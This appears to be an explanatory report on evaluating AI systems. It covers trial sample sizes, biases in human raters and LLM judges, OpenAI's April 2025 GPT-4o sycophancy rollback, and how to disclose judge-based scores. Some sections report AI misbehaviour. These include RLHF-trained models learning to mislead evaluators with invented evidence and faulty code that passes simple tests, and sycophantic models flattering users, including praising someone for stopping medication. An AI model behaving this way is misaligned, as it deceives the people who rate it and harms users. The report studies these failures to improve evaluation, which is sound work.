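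To distinguish a 50% success rate from a 40% one, the company needs 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or 385 people per group. To distinguish 45% from 40%, it needs 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group.

| With the system | Without it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 45% | 40% | 1,530 |
| 42% | 40% | 9,490 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. At the Oxford researchers' rate of £2.25 per person, paying participants would cost about £1,700 for the 50% trial and about £6,900 for the 45% trial. A company with a popular product can afford either, but few could justify the trial in the last row. A company should plan its trial to detect the smallest difference that would change its decision, which may be smaller than the one it hopes to see.

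If a fifth of the participants are likely to drop out, the company should divide the required sample size by 0.8, which raises 385 to 481. Giving each person two tasks helps less than doubling the number of participants would, because someone who does well on one task is more likely to do well on the other. An update that only has to be no worse than the old version still needs a large trial. If both versions succeed 40% of the time, ruling out a loss of five percentage points or more takes about 1,510 people per group.

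### What an inconclusive trial says

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed most of this advice and still got an unclear answer. They tested whether language models help untrained people do the kind of laboratory work someone could misuse to make a virus. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to the leading models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet with language models blocked. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks for eight weeks, and the main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them.

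Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This doesn't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, which about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and at the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula above, telling 13.2% from 6.6% takes about 320 people per group. The trial also couldn't rule out the relative effect it was designed to find, because the planned 2.15-fold improvement lies inside the interval.

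Still, with so few successes among 77 people, the true completion rate for novices like these, using mid-2025 models, was probably below 13%, far short of the 40% the researchers had planned for.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered analysis. A team that expects few complete successes should register the intermediate steps as an outcome.

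Which end of the interval matters depends on the decision. A developer worried about misuse has to look at the upper end, because this trial does not rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success. The lower end, where success falls by a quarter, matters to a developer claiming that its product helps people. A finding of "no significant difference" should not reassure either developer.

Dropouts also affected the results. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). A team that could choose its analysis after seeing both results would have been tempted to choose the second.

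The models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst case for frontier models. A developer can shorten the delay, but not remove it, if it keeps the tasks, approvals and recruitment ready for the next model. A trial is therefore most useful when the developer also measures how much better the new model is than the one participants used.

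### When people's judgement fails

Human ratings have faults of their own, and the best-documented is that raters trust a confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

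| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the rise they found from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance. They also knew what they were looking for. But the 22-point gap between the two groups' counts on assertive answers is too large to be chance. The instructions on the form were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many crowdworkers probably didn't.

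Overall scores hid factual errors even more. When separate raters gave each answer a mark out of five, a refusal to answer lowered the mark far more than a factual error did. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to find errors, or combining the verdicts of several raters. Combining verdicts helps only if some of the raters check the facts, since raters who all trust the same confident answer will all miss its errors.

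Training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on human feedback in the standard way, then asked people whether the models' answers were correct. In one task, the models answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers. After training, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the reward model, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

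This is over-optimisation with a person in place of the LLM judge. The trained models learned to cite selective or invented evidence, and on a programming task they wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to try. The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, and the models had seven billion parameters, so the figures don't apply directly to raters with more time or to current models. Giving raters more time is an obvious remedy.

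Sometimes the LLM judge is right and the people are wrong. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI compared human verdicts on factual claims with those of a model that could search the web, and the two agreed on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI looked at the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. OpenAI was assessing its own grader, but its finding fits what Hosking and colleagues found about crowdworkers.

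Another reason user ratings are a poor guide to accuracy is that people like agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different personalities and tested them on factual questions while a user pushed for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6%, and a very sycophantic version 8.7%. They then had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and satisfying than the others, and didn't rate the unmodified model significantly differently from the very sycophantic one.

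Those conversations were about opinions, so the users weren't approving false answers. The study also found no difference in the quality of emails that another 198 people wrote with the models' advice. But an LLM judge graded the emails, and with about 50 people per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more.

Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again, although it had left them less inclined to apologise. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken the effect in the version of the study published in *Science*, which had 2,405 participants. Warning raters about sycophancy may therefore not be enough to correct their ratings.

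### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o ran into nearly all of these problems. The company published its account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

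Before release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The results were generally good in both the automated tests on fixed sets of prompts and the A/B tests, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI's own expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

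OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers despite the testers' unease, and released the model between Thursday 24 April and Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported, including a reply that praised someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

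The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a more critical account. It reports that the new version won the A/B tests because users came back more often, that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had explicitly called it sycophantic, and that managers released it to favour engagement. OpenAI says that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, people inside the company raised concerns and good results with users outweighed them.

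The A/B tests were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of helping them would likely do well on that test. Training a model against an LLM judge and then evaluating it with the same judge creates the same problem, and replacing the judge with real people didn't fix it.

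Expert unease should not always override conflicting results. Testers have their own tastes, and some will dislike any change of tone. Companies also rarely report publicly on updates that worried testers but turned out fine, so outsiders cannot tell how often such warnings are false alarms.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI said its main lesson was that problems with a model's behaviour should be able to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its automated and A/B tests. It also concluded that no launch is "small" and promised to announce even subtle updates. It said it might let volunteers try some models early.

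OpenAI did some of this for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored sycophancy directly and used the score in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B tests now measured sycophancy as well as whether people liked the model. But if the same scorer supplied both the training signal and the test results, part of the improvement may be over-optimisation to that scorer.

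In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but users objected so strongly that it gave the model back to paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026.

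Outside evidence has begun to appear. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI hadn't arranged any independent verification of its fixes. By October 2026, two outside studies cited in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* had found newer models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions. The article also reports OpenAI's figure that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long, simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86%. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, and the courts haven't yet settled what caused it.

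These results all describe how the models behave. They don't show whether OpenAI would now hold back a release because a few testers felt uneasy, which was the promise that mattered most in April 2025.

### A procedure for conflicting results

When simulated scores, user ratings and expert opinions disagree, it is better to start with what each source could have detected than to follow the majority. Majority rule would have approved the GPT-4o update by two to one.

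1. **List the faults that each source could have detected.** A good result counts against a fault only if that test would probably have come out worse had the fault been there. The automated tests for GPT-4o didn't look for sycophancy, so their good results said almost nothing about it.

2. **Estimate how far each result should change the company's mind.** Suppose that 5% of updates are seriously sycophantic. Users like 90% of those and 60% of sound updates, while testers feel uneasy about 50% of the sycophantic ones and 10% of the sound ones. A good A/B result then *raises* the chance of sycophancy, from 5% to about 7%. If the testers are uneasy as well, it rises to 28%. The inputs are invented and treat the two results as independent, but a company can put in its own guesses and see whether the answer still worries it.

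3. **Make the concern specific.** Ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them and for a description of the fault that someone else could apply. "It feels off" can become "it supports a plan that a sensible friend would question".

4. **Run a test whose result depends on which explanation is right.**

| Conflict | Possible explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and users are positive, experts are uneasy | The model has a fault that nobody measured, or the experts dislike the new style | Have people who don't know which version is which count the fault in old and new conversations |
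| Scores are good, users are unhappy | The judge has a bias, or users dislike being corrected | Have experts check the answers that users disliked |
| Scores are bad, users and experts are happy | The judge is wrong, or people missed the errors | Have a specialist check the disputed answers with sources and no time limit |
| Users are happy but do no better at the task | The system pleases without helping, or the trial was too small | Repeat the trial with enough people to detect the smallest useful gain |

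Such a test can be quick. If the old version supports bad plans in 5% of suitable conversations and the new one in 15%, about 140 conversations with each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small team could read them in a few days.

5. **Decide beforehand what result will allow the release**, and who will make the decision. That person shouldn't be someone whose success depends on how often users come back.

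6. **Hold the release** if the suspected harm is serious or hard to undo and no test capable of detecting it has come back clean. Otherwise a staged release can serve as the test, provided that it measures the suspected fault and not just whether users are happy.

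## Reporting the gap between simulated and human results

People who read a simulated result usually can't rerun the test, so they depend on what the developer tells them about it.

### What a reader needs to know

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which role the model played: annotator, judge or user | An annotator's mistakes change the trained model, a judge's change the score, and a simulated user's change the conversation. |
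| The exact model, version, settings and prompt | When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. |
| Whether the developer trained the tested model, or chose its settings, with the same judge | The score may be a product of over-optimisation. |
| Who the human raters were, how many took part, and what instructions they had | A judge can match these raters and still disagree with the people who will use the product. |
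| How often people agreed with each other, and how often the judge agreed with them, with intervals | A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is good if two people agree 78% of the time, and poor if they agree 95% of the time. |
| Raw and corrected scores | The correction can change which model is ahead. |
| The direction of known errors | The reader can tell whether the true figure is probably higher or lower. |
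| Populations, languages and tasks that the human check left out | The judge's accuracy there is unknown. |
| Claims that nobody tested with people | Readers otherwise tend to assume that the human check covered everything. |

A single agreement figure can hide wide variation between the aspects being rated. Kim cites a 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues that compared an LLM's ratings of empathic communication with experts' ratings. Across 21 aspects of the conversations, agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on a weighted form of kappa. A developer who reported only the average would mislead readers interested in the aspects with the lowest agreement.

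The direction of a judge's error can change as the tested model improves. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates the share of good answers when the true share is below a certain point, and understates it above that point:

turning point = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For the invented model A, whose judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the judge's score matches the human approval rate when that rate is 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%. People would approve about 73% of A's answers, so the judge's score is too high. If a later version of A reached 95% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge's score would be about 92%, which is too low. A report therefore has to specify whether the judge's score was too high or too low for the model tested, not just that the judge is lenient.

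An interval around a raw score doesn't account for the judge's bias. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 judged answers and a fairly ordinary judge, the 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate. Their interval around the corrected score, which also accounts for uncertainty in the human ratings, contained it about 95% of the time.

### Where the disclosure belongs

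Any sentence that reports a result should also identify who judged it, including in titles, abstracts and chart captions. "Users prefer our model" is false if the preferences came from a language model, even if an appendix names the judge. Anyone who quotes only the abstract will repeat the mistake. The methods section can describe the raters and report the agreement rates, and the appendix can hold the full prompt and detailed tables.

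Vague wording can also mislead readers, even if it is accurate. If an abstract reports that a model "wins 70% of comparisons", many readers will assume that people judged them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method for describing in words what a language model's individual neurons respond to. Its abstract reports that these descriptions beat rival ones "by 2–3× in head-to-head comparisons", but readers learn only in the body of the paper that a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, was the judge.

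Here is that claim after two invented ones, each with a more accurate version:

| Claim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "Users prefer our new assistant." | "An LLM judge preferred the new assistant's answers to the old one's on 58% of 500 test questions." |
| "Our agent resolves 78% of customer requests." | "Our agent resolved 78% of requests from simulated customers. We have not tested it with people." |
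| Our descriptions win head-to-head comparisons by two to three times. | "In most of our tests, an LLM judge chose our descriptions two to three times as often as the rival ones." |

The second correction can matter a lot. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the agent succeeded in up to 78% of conversations with simulated customers but only 64% with people. The third correction adds "in most of our tests" because the paper's results show a near tie with one rival on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

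### A disclosure for models A and B

Suppose models A and B answer customers' questions for a shop, and the developer has the results worked out earlier. A bad disclosure might read:

> We evaluated both models on 2,000 customer questions using an LLM judge that agrees with human raters 87% of the time. Model A outperformed model B, 80% to 78%, showing that users prefer it. The appendix gives details.

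Every number in that paragraph is correct. With some further invented details, a good disclosure might read:

> An LLM judge, Judge X (version of 3 March 2026, temperature 0, prompt in Appendix A), produced our main scores by marking 2,000 answers from each model as acceptable or unacceptable. We did not train either model on the judge's verdicts, but we used them to choose model A's instructions from ten candidates. Three paid raters in the UK, all with experience in customer service, then marked a random sample of another 200 answers from each model without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names. Two raters agreed on 84% of answers (95% interval 81% to 87%), and the judge agreed with a single rater on 83% (80% to 86%). The judge approved 80% of A's answers and 78% of B's. Of the answers that most raters rejected, it approved 40% of A's (27% to 53%) and 30% of B's (18% to 42%),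 so its scores are too high for both models, and probably more so for A. Corrected for the judge's error rates on each model, the scores are 73% for A (64% to 81%) and 74% for B (67% to 81%). We cannot tell which model people would approve of more often. All the questions were in English and concerned orders and refunds. We have not tested either model with customers or checked whether its answers solved their problems.

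The bad version is wrong because no users took part. The judge also marked each answer separately, so it never expressed a preference between the models.

Its agreement figure of 87% is also hard to interpret, because it compares the judge with the majority of three raters and there is no figure for how often people agree with each other. The good version compares the judge's agreement with a single rater to the agreement between two raters, and finds them about the same. Even that doesn't justify the claim that A is better, because the judge accepts more of A's bad answers, which is visible only in the separate error rates. The good version suggests this happened because the developer picked A's instructions by the judge's score, which may have favoured instructions that make A's faults harder for the judge to detect.

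The results don't support "outperformed" either. The raw lead of two points is small enough to be chance, and after correction, B is ahead by about one point, with an interval from −10 to +12. The good version is less flattering to the developer, but a manager can see from it that the test was too small to choose between the models.

### What some recent papers disclose

Avrahamy and colleagues disclose more than their abstract suggests. In the body of the paper, they name the judge and refer to its validation. The appendix contains the judge's full prompt, which includes a warning against favouring longer descriptions, and examples of comparisons that the new method lost. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

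The appendix also reports an Alternative Annotator Test, which tests whether a judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its members does. Three graduate students in language processing each rated 50 comparisons without knowing which method had produced which description. With a tolerance of 0.15, the judge won against all three. Even without the tolerance, its average score was higher than the students' (0.897 versus 0.885). A second judge, which matched descriptions to examples, won against two of the three students.

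From this the paper concludes that the judges can reliably replace human annotators in these tasks. But the validation section doesn't report how often the three students themselves preferred the new descriptions, which would be the most useful number for checking the claim in the abstract. A judge can match individual raters well and still have a small, consistent bias towards one method. A win rate based on one student's 50 comparisons would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to check a lead of two or three to one. The section also gives no confidence intervals and no plain agreement rate between the students.

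Such a bias could arise because an older Gemini model wrote the new descriptions and a newer Gemini model judged them. This probably doesn't matter in the comparison with one rival method, because the same older model wrote that rival's descriptions too. The other rival's descriptions came from another team's system, so any bias towards Gemini's writing would help the new method. The paper reports these facts but doesn't connect them. The problem doesn't affect the paper's tests of whether a description matches what makes a neuron fire, because those tests measure the neuron directly.

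*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* gives more detail about its raters. It reports their number (451), their ages (18 to 80, averaging 39), the share who were women (44%) and the website that recruited them. It says that they were playing a role and came from one mostly English-speaking US population, and that the results may not extend to areas such as coding or medicine. The researchers also repeated the comparison with a different agent and found that the ranking of simulators largely held. The abstract says that simulators inflate agents' success rates, but the four simulators trained to imitate people lowered them. The paper mentions this exception in a footnote, not in the abstract.

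Developers' reports can also be informative. The GPT-5 system card gives the rate at which OpenAI's fact-checking model disagreed with people and which of them tended to be right. It also reports that OpenAI used its sycophancy score in training, so readers know that over-optimisation is possible.

These three examples don't show what is typical. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) gives a broader count for one area. It surveys 33 papers, published by November 2025, that used LLM judges in work on several languages or on languages with little training data. Twenty-three compared the judge with people or with known correct labels in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither.

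The 70% figure overstates how many studies checked their judge properly, because some checked the wrong language. Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge of conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, which, according to the survey, is the language that least needs such a check. Duwal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge text in Nepali and justified this by citing earlier work on how many languages the model handles. In the studies that did test judges in less common languages, agreement with people often fell. Watts and colleagues (2024), for instance, found especially low agreement for Bengali and Odia when the judge graded answers one at a time.

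The survey covers only papers from one archive whose titles or abstracts mention both LLM judges and these languages, so its percentages don't apply to AI research in general.

### What reporting guidance asks for

Recent guidance from researchers agrees that a judge needs a check against people, but differs on what to do with the result.

Lee and colleagues recommend using the human ratings to correct the score, then reporting the corrected rate with an interval that covers uncertainty from both the judged answers and the human-rated ones. But they assume that people don't disagree, or that an agreed procedure has settled their disagreements. A developer could therefore follow the method exactly without reporting that the raters agreed on, say, only 60% of answers.

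Fiedler also asks for details of the correction itself, including the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, the number of human-rated answers, and the kind of randomness each interval reflects. The report should also say whether the developer measured the judge's error rates separately for each model or used one set for all of them, and if so, justify using one set.

That last detail can change which of models A and B ranks higher. If the developer pooled the human ratings of both models and used one specificity of about 0.65, the corrected scores would be 75% for A and 72% for B. With separate error rates, they are 73% and 74%. The developer could therefore choose the winner by choosing the method, and a reader who saw only "corrected scores" couldn't tell. Fiedler also asks for the difference between the two models' values of J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Here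 it is 0.10, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.29, so 200 ratings of each model are too few to show whether the judge treats them differently. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it doesn't justify pooling the ratings.

Fiedler's checklist covers statistics but not who the raters were. The survey of multilingual papers recommends checking the judge in every language where it will be used, having people rate at least a small part of the data, and stating the raters' language skills, their expertise and the population they represent. It also provides a checklist for authors and reviewers.

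*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends reporting a simulated user's behaviour, the task outcomes and the user ratings separately, because a simulator can resemble people in one of these respects and not in another. Once people have attempted a sample of the tasks, researchers should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stayed the same.

Teams typically collect expert ratings on whatever items are convenient, show that a judge's agreement with them passes some threshold, and from then on report only the judge's scores. Kim objects to checking the judge once and then discarding the human ratings, and would instead make those ratings the main result and use the judge to make them more precise. This seems the best of the approaches for a decision about release, because the reported number then estimates what people think.

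*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It applies to the model reports, or system cards, that developers publish with new models. Its three lead authors worked from an earlier checklist and revised their draft after specialists commented on it. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest.

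*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three leading developers' reports from spring 2025. Those reports came out before the standard did, so the results can show where reporting needed improvement, but not whether developers follow STREAM. The standard is also narrow enough that a developer could satisfy all of it and still publish an unsupported claim that users prefer its chatbot.

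### Cost, confidentiality and page limits

Human raters are expensive, and for some languages or specialisms a small team may not find qualified ones at all. A team that skips human validation for these reasons can still disclose this with little effort, by writing "no people checked these scores" and limiting its claims to what the judge preferred.

Some validation is also cheaper than teams may expect. If a team's judge predicts human ratings well (an R² of 0.70) and scores 400 answers, then by Kim's formula 100 human ratings are enough to match the precision of 200. Those 100 ratings would cost between $100 and $1,000 at the $1 to $10 per rating that Lambert describes, though experts can charge far more.

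A team that has paid for human ratings should also report the plain average of those ratings. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the researchers' correction to give a more precise estimate than that average, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval's easier comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Reporting the average adds one line to a table and lets readers see whether the judge improved the estimate.

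**Confidentiality.** Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. If a company publishes its judge's prompt, other developers can tune their models to score well with that judge, and some test questions about weapons would be dangerous to release. Neither reason applies to most of the checklist. A company can still say that a model did the judging, whether it trained against that judge, how many people checked the verdicts and how often they agreed. It can also show the prompt to an outside evaluator and publish that evaluator's findings. Under STREAM, a partial disclosure can earn half points. If a company won't reveal even the agreement rate, readers have no reason to treat its judge's score as evidence about people.

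**Page limits.** The full disclosure for models A and B takes about 250 words, which is too long for an abstract, but one sentence is enough there: "An LLM judge approved 80% of A's answers and 78% of B's, but after correction with human ratings we could not tell the models apart." The rest can go in the methods section and an appendix. Avrahamy and colleagues' validation takes up less than half a page of their appendix, and naming the judge in their abstract would have added only a few words.

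A harder problem is that disclosing a lenient judge can make a team's paper look weaker than one from a rival that never checked. Authors can't fix this alone, but reviewers and customers can ask both teams the same questions and treat a missing answer as a sign that nobody checked.
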